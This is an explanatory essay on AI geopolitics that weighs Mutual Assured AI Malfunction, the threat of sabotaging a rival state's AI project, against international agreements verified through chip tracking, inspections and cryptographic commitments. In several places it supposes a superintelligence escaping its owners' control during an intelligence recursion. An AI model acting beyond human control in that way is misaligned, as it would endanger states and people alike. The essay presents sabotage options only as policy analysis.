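# Deterrence and Unilateral Monitoring as a Rival to Verified AI Treaties

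## Two ways to stop a rival state's dangerous AI project

A government that fears another state's artificial intelligence (AI) project can try to stop it in two broad ways. It can act alone, spying on the project and threatening to sabotage it, or it can negotiate binding limits on both states, with inspections to check that each complies. Researchers had been working on inspection for some years when *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gave priority to the threat of sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect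 its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

### What the watching government fears

These projects might lead to superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A rival that built such a system and kept control of it could use it to speed up every kind of military research. Some results, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, would give the rival a large advantage but leave nuclear deterrence in place. Others would undo it by letting the rival find submarines at sea, locate every mobile missile launcher, or shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting position a strategic monopoly, in which one state can impose its will on the rest.

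The rival might also build the system and lose control of it. That would endanger its neighbours as well as itself, so the watching government has reason to worry whether the project succeeds or fails. For deterrence, a project is "destabilizing" when another state believes it could lead to either outcome, even if its owner sincerely regards it as an ordinary commercial product.

Both fears centre on what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research and development in which AI systems build their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The first state to achieve this might outpace all others, and its own engineers might no longer be able to follow what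 the systems were doing.

Governments have considered drastic steps against a rival's technology before. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

### Why a promise to stop does not settle the matter

If the rival announces that it has ended its project, an outsider can confirm very little of this. The model and its code are files that the rival can copy and store anywhere, and it can switch the chips that trained the model to ordinary work, such as running office software, by the next day.

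Andreas Kluth's column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* compares the position of the United States and China to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the game's usual form, each player most prefers to race alone, then for both to stop, then for both to race, and least prefers to stop alone. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had stopped. Kluth would prefer the two countries to play Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can bring down a stag together but a hunter who breaks away gets only a rabbit. In that game, both players most prefer joint restraint, and the only reason to break away is doubt that the other player will cooperate.

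Whether good information is enough to make both states stop depends on how they rank the outcomes. In a Stag Hunt it may be enough, because each state will want to stop once it can see that its rival has. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, a state does better by continuing even if it can see that its rival has stopped, so only the prospect of a penalty will hold it back. A government rarely knows how its rival ranks the outcomes, so it has to plan for both games.

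The same doubt limits even people who want to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called for AI to improve more slowly, although he runs Anthropic, one of the leading American developers. But he tied the size of any slowdown to American companies' lead, writing that if they slow by more than that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Zilan Qian quotes the passage in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and reports that when she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody seemed to have a clear answer.

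### Information and a response

Whether a government relies on threats or a treaty, it needs a way to find out what the rival is doing and a way to respond if the rival exceeds set limits. Hendrycks and colleagues give espionage and sabotage as examples for a government that relies on threats, and verification and joint off-switches, which let the parties shut a project down together, for one that relies on a treaty. The table adds other common instruments.

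| | Without the rival's consent | By agreement with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Satellites, intercepted communications, human sources, cyber espionage | Declarations, on-site inspection, checks on chips and on the work they do |
| Response to a violation | Covert sabotage, open cyberattack, military strikes | Joint off-switches, agreed penalties, withdrawal of benefits |

Some treaty proposals combine the two approaches. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *TIME* magazine for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with signatories willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike.

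### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means making an act less attractive by attaching penalties to it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis of Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal, sets out the standard parts: an unwanted act, a red line that triggers a response, and a threat, which is a commitment to impose a penalty if the other side crosses the line. In its example, the United States wants to prevent a large-scale Chinese attack on Taiwan. The implicit red line is the start of that attack, and the threat includes possible American military intervention and severe economic damage.

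The red line can differ from the act a state wants to deter. A government that wants to prevent superintelligence might draw its line at the start of an intelligence recursion, or much earlier, at the construction of a data centre above a certain size. Deterrence works only if the rival cannot commit the act without crossing the line, and the deterring state can explain the line clearly and notice when the rival crosses it.

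A threat also has to be credible. The rival must believe that the state making it has both the technical capability to carry it out and the will to do so despite the consequences for itself. A country with missiles that could destroy a data centre may still fail to persuade anyone that it would fire them at a nuclear power.

Deterrence takes two forms. In deterrence by denial, the rival expects its act to fail. The classic example is arming an ally so that it can resist an invasion, and a believable plan to corrupt a training run is another. In deterrence by punishment, the rival expects to end up worse off even if the act succeeds, as when a government threatens economic sanctions. Threatening to attack a rival's power stations is deterrence by denial if the stations supply the AI project, and deterrence by punishment if they supply the capital.

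A simple expected-value sketch brings these parts together. Let G be what the rival stands to gain from a successful project. Let d be the chance that the watching state detects it, w the chance that the watching state then acts, and s the chance that the action stops the project. Let C be any further harm that the action inflicts. All of these are the rival's own estimates. Leaving aside the price of the project and the danger that it poses to its owner, the rival expects to gain

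G × (1 − d × w × s) − d × w × C

and a rival that weighs costs against benefits holds back when the result is below zero. Denial works through s and punishment through C, while detection and will multiply both. Take invented figures: a gain of 100, an 80 per cent chance of detection, and even odds both that the watching state acts and that its action works. The further harm must then exceed 200 to deter. If the chance of detection falls to 40 per cent, it must exceed 450. The same sum describes a treaty, with d standing for the chance that inspectors find a violation and w for the chance that the other parties do something about it.

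### Monitoring, verification and breakout time

Unilateral monitoring means gathering information about a rival's projects without its consent. Verification means checking compliance with an agreement by methods the inspected state has accepted. Between the two are what arms control calls "national technical means", a state's own instruments, chiefly satellites, which it uses to check a treaty partner from outside. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, relied on them to check compliance. Each side would have flown the same satellites anyway, but the treaty added a promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide things from them. The superpowers' nuclear treaties did not provide for inspectors on the ground until the 1987 agreement to eliminate intermediate-range missiles.

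However a state gets its information, it must detect a rival's dangerous project, decide what to do and respond within the breakout time. This is the time the rival would need to go from permitted activity to the forbidden capability. In the dispute over Iran, it meant the time needed to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement aimed to extend that from two or three months to at least a year, so that other governments could notice an attempt to build a bomb, debate it and act. MIRI applies the idea to the gap between an acceptable use of AI, such as autonomous software development, and a decisive advantage, such as a cyberweapon that can disable a nuclear arsenal.

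### Why large training runs depend on chips and data centres

Both approaches assume that there is something physical to watch. For the most advanced AI there is, because of the way developers train it.

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this an enormous number of times. Developers measure the total computation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. One H100 would therefore need about 8,000 years to finish a 10^26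 FLOP run. Finishing in three months would take about 32,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 45 megawatts with their servers and cooling, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

Ordinary processors are far too slow for this, so developers need specialised chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. The chips also have to work closely together. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, while an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 25 chips. Developers split the model across many chips, which pass partial results to one another within each step. They also run many copies of the model in parallel on different examples, and the copies must combine their corrections before the next step starts. A slow connection leaves expensive hardware idle. The cheapest remedy is to put the chips in one building or on one campus, with short, fast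 links between them. Developers can join distant sites, but this takes more engineering effort and often slows training.

An intelligence recursion would need chips on a large scale too, since each of those thousands of artificial researchers has to run on something.

This is why Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, the material whose control let states enforce nuclear rules and negotiate nuclear treaties. The chip supply was also concentrated when they wrote, with the world depending on Taiwan for high-end AI chips. MIRI likewise points to chip fabrication and the concentration of compute in data centres as places where a government could set limits that others can monitor. But the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, so an observer who sees a data centre can tell roughly how much computing its owner can do, but much less about what the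 owner is doing with it.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

By late 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building AI. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI but said human researchers still controlled the process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check these findings. On 30 November Amodei said that AI models could not yet build their successors without human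 intervention but might be able to "in the near future". Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that Anthropic would now wait 14 days before letting a new advanced model help build the next one.

Meanwhile, the United States and China continued to compete. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese entities can rent. Three days later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent added that American laboratories had to maintain their technological lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*,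 published in December, estimates that lead at about six or seven months, or 13 or 14 if Chinese developers could not follow American ones so closely.

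## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

In March 2025, when Hendrycks and colleagues published their paper, the best-known American plan for superintelligence was to build it first. In a podcast interview that month, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks described the plan as extending the US lead, building superintelligence and then telling other countries what to do. He thought China had come too close for either country to count on a large lead. He also doubted that other governments would let anyone carry out such a plan, and the case for deterrence is based on that doubt.

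### Why a rival would act before the project succeeds

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* argues that a superintelligence would endanger a rival government whether or not its owner kept control of it. The rival would therefore probably threaten sabotage or carry it out.

A promise of peaceful use would do little to reassure a rival state. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, write that Russia, for example, would hardly stake its survival on American assurances. They add that even allies would have reason to worry, because a system that escaped its owner's control would threaten them too.

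The rival also could not safely assume that superintelligence would leave the balance of power intact. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that assuming this would mean betting that technology holds few surprises and that far greater intelligence would produce no destabilizing breakthrough.

A rough sum shows why a small chance of disaster might be enough to make a government act. Let p be the chance that the project, left alone, ends in domination by its owner or in loss of control. Let L be the harm this would do to the watching state, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and K the cost of the sabotage to the state that carries it out, including any retaliation. Acting is worthwhile when

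p × s × L > K

Suppose, for illustration, that L is 1,000, s is one half and p is only 5 per cent. The left side is then 25. Quiet interference that costs 10 is worthwhile, but a missile strike that costs 200 is worthwhile only if p exceeds 40 per cent. A threat to national survival makes L very large, so a government has reason to act on weak evidence if it has a low-cost way to do so. It also has reason to act early, since a rival that already controls a superintelligence may be able to block any sabotage.

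Hendrycks expects sabotage when an AI capability threatens the balance of power between large states. But he expects those states to cooperate in keeping an AI with expert knowledge of viruses from spreading, because it would help terrorists more than it would help a superpower.

### Why the authors think sabotage would be easy

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states with a motive to stop the project already have the means. Frontier AI needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily move them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

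An owner could try to close these gaps, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to be slow and expensive. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. The extra cost would leave less money for chips, and replacing the chips later would be harder. Hackers and disloyal insiders could still reach the project, and a rival could interfere during construction.

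Secrecy looks no easier. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that a government could not hide a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert from satellites, and that people would notice if several hundred leading researchers disappeared. He called the American companies basically "an open book" for Chinese intelligence. Many of their top researchers are Chinese citizens. He was not accusing them of spying, but he thought Beijing could pressure them through relatives at home. The companies would lose much of their talent if they dismissed these researchers.

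Most of this evidence concerns American projects. Hendrycks also said the United States should get better at spying on AI programmes abroad, which suggests that he did not think China's were as easy to spy on. Mutual deterrence requires both sides to be vulnerable, but the case that American projects are vulnerable is much more detailed than the case that Chinese ones are.

If both sides are vulnerable, a government that seeks a monopoly has to assume that a rival will disable its project before completion. This is mainly deterrence by denial, because the government expects to fail. It works even if the government doesn't know who would sabotage the project. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that MAIM works by pre-emption and so, unlike nuclear deterrence, does not depend on retaliation against an identified attacker.

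### A claim about the present and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", because destabilizing projects are fairly easy to sabotage. They advise governments to maintain this situation deliberately and make it safer. They recommend a conditional threat, together with steps to limit its use, and deny that they are advocating attacks.

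The factual claim may mean that the United States and China could disrupt each other's projects today, and the authors have some evidence for this, at least in the American case. It may instead mean that the two countries already deter each other, which requires each government to know that the other is prepared to act. Hendrycks did not claim this in the interview with Frazier and colleagues. He said he was describing where the world might be later, and that the idea was probably not yet on China's radar, in which case the threat could not yet influence China's decisions.

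In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja accepted that most people did not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but predicted that norms would adapt as security officials grasped the danger. They argued that governments would prepare in the meantime anyway, because spying on a rival's AI and developing attacks on its data centres are part of the job for intelligence agencies and military cyber units, even when the stakes are low.

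Some later evidence suggests that American strategists take the idea seriously. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reported on a document by Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes considered what the United States should do if China were first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds human reasoning. His options included sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack and, if that failed, missiles and bombs. He described bombing as the last and most dangerous option, although the headline makes the document sound like a call for it. A former official's list is not government policy, and it doesn't show what Beijing would do.

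According to a reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the writer Robert Wright objects that, on current forecasts, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American projects, yet nobody seems to be doing so. This is weak evidence, because successful covert sabotage might look like an ordinary technical failure, and an adversary might prefer to steal from a project that it could destroy. But the apparent lack of sabotage fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that governments are not yet frightened enough.

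Critics warn that bad intelligence could lead to a premature attack, and that a sudden breakthrough could cause panic. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Much depends on whether states are going to consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends. If they are, it makes sense to give them rules and ways to communicate. But if they would otherwise have left each other's projects alone, a government that announces a policy of sabotage adds a new danger.

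### The alternatives the authors reject

Hendrycks and colleagues set their proposal against three others.

Under a hands-off strategy, the government would place no restrictions on AI developers, chips or models. Companies would not have to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, they could publish the weights of their most advanced models, and chip makers could sell to anyone, including adversaries. Supporters say that restrictions would slow innovation and let China win, and that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks disputes the claim about defenders, telling Frazier and colleagues that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure favour the attacker. He also said that a government that imposes no reporting duties may find itself in a crisis without knowing what its own companies can do.

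Under a moratorium, the major powers would stop AI development, either at once or when tests showed that a model had some hazardous ability, such as advanced hacking. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that armed forces want exactly such abilities, so a test result that alarms safety researchers may give generals a reason to continue. It calls a treaty without verification "toothless" because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would carry on itself. It also argues that states will break a treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force.

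This criticism is strong against a voluntary halt or a treaty that rests on trust, but much weaker against a treaty with working inspections, because the complaint about secret work assumes that nobody can check. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves describe recent research on verification as early but promising. The point about enforcement still applies, because even if every inspection works perfectly, somebody has to make violators stop, and advocates of treaties need to explain how.

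The third alternative is a monopoly, in which one project gets so far ahead that no one can challenge it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The authors imagine such a project as a desert compound filled with chips and leading researchers. China could see it from space, would know what it was for, and would have strong reason to attack it before it succeeded. Even if the project escaped sabotage and stayed under control, it might produce no decisive weapon. The United States would then have provoked China severely and gained little.

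The authors' case against a monopoly rests partly on how close China is to the United States in AI, and one of them, Schmidt, has since lowered his estimate of the gap. *AI Could Be Dangerous, So It's Best To Give Total Control*, a blog post hostile to Schmidt, quotes a 2026 talk in which he put China "within six months" of the United States, down from his estimate of one to two years a year earlier. In the same talk he said that the controls on chip exports to China, which he had supported, were beginning to fail. ZN.ua's *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»*, a Ukrainian news report, also gives his estimate as about half a year.

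A narrow gap makes it less likely that one country could pull far ahead by ordinary means. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of MAIM, cite the gap to question whether either country could gain a decisive advantage. If neither could, a rival would have much less to fear and so less reason for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead might be enough if the leading country used it to start an intelligence recursion, which could turn a few months' lead into an advantage that nobody could overcome. The case for MAIM therefore assumes that a recursion might give one country a decisive advantage even though ordinary competition will not.

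### The escalation ladder

A government that wants to stop a project can choose from a series of increasingly forceful steps, which strategists call an escalation ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues begin theirs with espionage and end it with conflict outside the field of AI.

| Rung | What the state does | What changes at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Gathers information about the project | The state learns what it might target but leaves the project intact |
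| Covert sabotage | Interferes with the project in secret | The project suffers, but the state can deny responsibility |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts the project visibly | The rival knows that someone has attacked it and must decide how to respond |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres | The state uses weapons on a rival's territory and may kill people |
| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | The conflict spreads beyond AI |

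The authors call attacks on a rival's AI project "maiming attacks". They think states could usually avoid physical ones, and Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that such strikes would be "pretty needless". The lower rungs of the escalation ladder keep K small in the sum given earlier. Quiet interference is a more believable threat than bombing because the attacker loses less by carrying it out.

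The rungs also let a government show how worried it is. Limited interference can warn a rival that its project has gone too far and that stronger measures may follow, but only if the rival recognises the warning. Covert sabotage is a poor signal because the project's owner may mistake it for a software fault. A government that wants to send a message has to reveal something, either through diplomats or by attacking openly.

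Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues raise a different problem. A state loses about as much by halting its project as it does if a rival sabotages it, so it may decide that it has little to lose by trying. In the previous section's formula, C is zero if sabotage does no further harm, and the state's expected gain can never be negative. Only the price of the project can then discourage it. With a gain of 100 and a price of 30, the state holds back only if it thinks the chance of being stopped is above 70 per cent. The figures used earlier put that chance at 20 per cent.

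Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. If other states make their most severe threats against the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, the rival has a reason to choose safer ones. If it protects itself, it must spend money on defence that would otherwise go to research. And if it fortifies its project while refusing to negotiate, other governments learn something about its intentions and can justify a stronger response. This is a more modest aim than stopping a bid for superintelligence altogether, but Hendrycks and Khoja doubt any state would press on at all costs if it expected this kind of resistance.

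### How to keep the threat limited

States that threaten each other's AI projects need to avoid starting a war by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side to understand the escalation ladder in advance and know that the other is ready to use it. A government that knows what a limited attack on an AI project looks like is less likely to mistake one for the start of a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep large numbers of AI chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, since deterrence works poorly on people who do not weigh the consequences.

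"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends that states develop better cyberattacks for use against threatening projects, so that leaders do not have to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities. Nuclear planners had a similar principle called city avoidance, under which each side aimed at military targets and spared the other's population. In a conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Hendrycks applied the principle to power supplies too, arguing that attacking a power station that also serves a city would be far more provocative than attacking one that serves only a data centre. Moving data centres away from people would make an attack less deadly and therefore easier to order. This makes the threat more credible but may also make an attack more likely.

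States would also have to distinguish destabilizing projects from ordinary AI services. The threat of sabotage should apply to a project close to an intelligence recursion, but not to a company that runs a chatbot or sells software to hospitals. Without such a distinction, a rival might feel entitled to attack any large data centre, and the owner would gain nothing by avoiding destabilizing projects. The exact line is disputed, but the intention is to leave most commercial AI alone. Hendrycks expects the large states to keep competing in robotics, chips and drones.

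The authors have connections to companies that would benefit from this arrangement. ChinaTalk's *Superintelligence Strategy with Dan Hendrycks* introduced Hendrycks as an adviser to the AI developer xAI and to Scale AI, which Wang founded. These connections are relevant because the proposal leaves commercial development largely free, though they do not make the argument wrong.

The owner of a data centre has to reveal something about its work to show that the work is permitted. The paper suggests inspections in which an AI system examines the work and reports only whether it complies, so that human inspectors do not learn commercial or military secrets. Hendrycks cited the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, as a case of states accepting less secrecy for the sake of stability. He also wanted American companies to report their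 models' abilities to their own government. He said China probably knew more about those companies than the American government did. A government in that position would find it hard to give a rival reliable assurances about what is happening in its own country.

The most unusual recommendation is that states leave their AI projects partly exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening a project in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. If a state began putting its project beyond the reach of sabotage, its rivals would have a reason to attack before the defences were finished, because they would be unable to stop the project later.

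The threat of sabotage is in tension with another part of the same strategy. The Center for AI Safety wants developers to guard model weights like classified intelligence to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but better security against thieves also makes a project harder for a foreign state to watch and disrupt. Hendrycks proposes less than complete protection. He told Frazier and colleagues that he was not asking companies to become secure against a superpower, which would take many years, hurt their competitiveness and make the situation less stable. In effect, a company should be able to keep out a criminal gang but not Chinese intelligence. It is not clear that a company can do this, because many of the same defences stop both.

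### Combining espionage and sabotage with joint controls

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a four-part scheme. A government can start with espionage and sabotage while its rival refuses to talk, and add verification and joint off-switches if relations improve.

The joint methods would make up for weaknesses in the unilateral ones. A spy may see only part of a project, and a government that fears the worst may then attack something harmless. Verification would give the owner a way to show that the project is harmless. A joint off-switch would give the parties an agreed way to halt a project without breaking into a rival's systems or firing a missile. The owner might still resist, but it would already have agreed to let the others halt the project.

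Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They expect states to accept inspections only when given a strong reason, and think the threat of sabotage could provide one. This narrows their disagreement with supporters of treaties, though many of those supporters would put the agreement first.

### How the standoff is meant to end

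Nuclear deterrence has lasted for generations, but Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM only to hold off destabilizing projects, and the conflict those projects would cause, "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can better verify.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want those years to end in a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their conclusion imagines that AI spreads through the economy and makes countries richer, and that leaders come to see more gain in trade and less in domination. As relations improve, states could begin an intelligence recursion together. They would proceed slowly, with multinational supervision, a low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits. A recursion that would justify sabotage if one state ran it alone thus becomes acceptable when rivals can watch it, help control it and expect a share of the results.

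Such a recursion would still be dangerous, and much would depend on who decided how much risk to accept. In 2025 Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he expected little from the companies, because he thought competition had largely fixed their behaviour in advance, whatever their leaders' personalities. In September 2026 he also warned, in *Suicidal Compassion*, that some utilitarians at AI companies might gamble with human extinction to create a universe full of happy AIs. A government that shares this worry has a reason to want outside supervision of its own country's developers as well as its rival's.

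## The case for agreements verified by inspection

Satellites can show a government where a rival's large data centres are, but not what the chips inside are computing. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, accept that espionage and cyberattacks can reveal a great deal, but doubt that either could give a government reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. A state that consents to inspection can provide that access by letting its rival's inspectors count the chips, check the code and rerun a sample of the computations to see whether they get the same result.

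### What consent makes possible

Consent also helps a state that has nothing to hide, because inspectors are less likely than spies to mistake a harmless data centre for a dangerous one. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 in every 100 large projects break a limit, and that intelligence agencies flag 80 per cent of the violators but also 20 per cent of the compliant projects. Out of 100 projects, they would flag 4 violators and 19 compliant projects, so about five in six alarms would be false. If inspectors caught just as many violators but flagged only 2 per cent of compliant projects, they would flag 4 violators and about 2 compliant projects. A government would have much better grounds for acting on such an alarm, and the owner of a compliant project would have a reason to let the inspectors in.

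An agreement can also set a precise limit on the size of training runs. Inspectors with access to the hardware might be able to tell whether a run used 10^24 operations or 10^25, and owners could then safely continue with anything below the limit. A government that relies on threats can announce the same limit but will struggle to check it from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from trade. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries, which blocks harmless uses along with military ones. If it could check how exported chips were used, American companies could sell more of them and the government could still prevent the uses it fears.

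Baker and colleagues also observe that legislators in both the United States and China have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind. Verification would let each country hold back only while it can see that the other is doing the same. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat to stop holding back can provide a penalty for defecting, which information alone does not.

The main drawback of consenting to inspection is that it can expose a state's secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which produced the Harack report, says an ideal scheme would show that a state is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. It notes that a scheme suitable for road traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the formula for Coca-Cola. A leading model's weights are much more like the formula, so researchers have worked hard on ways to prove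 compliance without showing inspectors the model.

### How the research developed

The field of AI verification began in 2020, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, in the newsletter amodo. A month before the release of the language model GPT-3, researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks published a joint paper that called for applying established computer-security techniques to AI.

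In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a way to check whether developers follow rules on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, and developers would keep records that let an inspector confirm how training had produced those weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. The same year Mauricio Baker, who later led the 2025 study, examined how states had verified nuclear agreements. He concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems of checking AI would be no worse than those that states had managed in nuclear arms control.

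Two surveys followed in 2024. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on detecting unauthorised development and leaves unauthorised use, such as putting AI into nuclear weapons systems, to later work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, written for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how the United States and China might each check where the other's chips are, whether anyone is using known chips for a large training run, and whether a model the other country submits for testing is the one it really uses.

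Under Scher and Thiergart's method, owners first declare their chips, and inspectors then visit, count them and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. Also, better methods of joint training may let several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each work as one large site.

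The owner then has to account for the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can perform about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 97 per cent of that time, the remaining 3 per cent is enough for just under 10^24 operations. This shows that the data centre alone could not have completed a forbidden run above 10^24, even if inspectors did not identify every job. But the argument fails if the owner can also use undeclared chips elsewhere.

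Scher and Thiergart concede that most of the methods they describe need years of research and development, but they are hopeful because physical access can often make up for missing technology. If a chip cannot securely report its location, for example, an inspector can go and look at it. They think states could verify many agreements even at short notice if governments have the political will to accept intrusive visits. They also note that the United States might not need an agreement, at least in the short term, if export controls and strong security preserved its lead.

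Researchers have continued to draw on nuclear inspection. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) one by one with the needs of AI inspectors.

### Six sources of evidence

In a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, Baker and colleagues consider rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. One possible rule would require developers to test how much a new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to fix any serious problem before releasing the model widely. Whatever the rule, inspectors have to check that chip owners describe their declared work accurately. They also have to check that owners have declared everything, by looking for unexplained activity in known data centres and for hidden collections of chips.

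Baker and colleagues draw on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to identify six ways to do this, which they call layers. They think each layer, if fully developed, could be enough to verify compliance on its own.

| Layer | Source of the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Records that the chip keeps of its own work | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a state may not trust |
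| Network taps | Data passing between chips, which jointly vetted devices intercept | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar signals, combined with repeats of declared work | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
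| Interviews | Inspectors' questions to staff | Depends on whether the staff can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepts and cyber espionage | More hostile, and hard for other countries to check |

The last row means that a state can sign an agreement and keep spying. Harack and colleagues also want governments to keep watching from outside, because a site is harder to hide from inspectors if a satellite or an informant may reveal it.

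How much each extra layer helps depends on whether the layers would fail independently. Suppose each of the six has a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation. If all six are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.6^6, or about 95 per cent. But a small, loyal team might defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews at once. If the six are worth only three independent layers, the chance falls to 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78 per cent.

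The layers that rely on people are the only ones that states could introduce with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they call the effectiveness of the personnel layers "unclear". Harack and colleagues think evidence from staff is too unreliable to support an agreement by itself. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend heavily on inspectors' physical access to the data centres.

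### How a state could prove compliance without revealing its model

Harack and colleagues suggest that two rival states jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. When one state runs its own data centre, the hardware there produces a short string of characters for each piece of data, including the code and the model. This string, a cryptographic commitment, does not reveal the data but lets anyone confirm later that the data has not changed. The state then sends the encrypted data to the neutral centre, which checks it against the strings, runs the other state's tests and releases only the results. The two states therefore do not have to show each other the model or the tests.

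Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce these strings. New networking equipment could also produce them, and states could use both so that a flaw in one would not defeat the system. In either case, inspectors would have to examine the hardware and then monitor it continuously, because the owner might otherwise alter it.

Baker and colleagues warn that verification can do harm by exposing sensitive information, hindering innovation and concentrating power. They suggest requiring several parties to approve the use of any device that can shut chips down as well as monitor them. They also point out that inspectors can only show that a developer followed a rule, so even perfect inspections will not make a dangerous model safe if the rule permits it.

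### How long preparation would take

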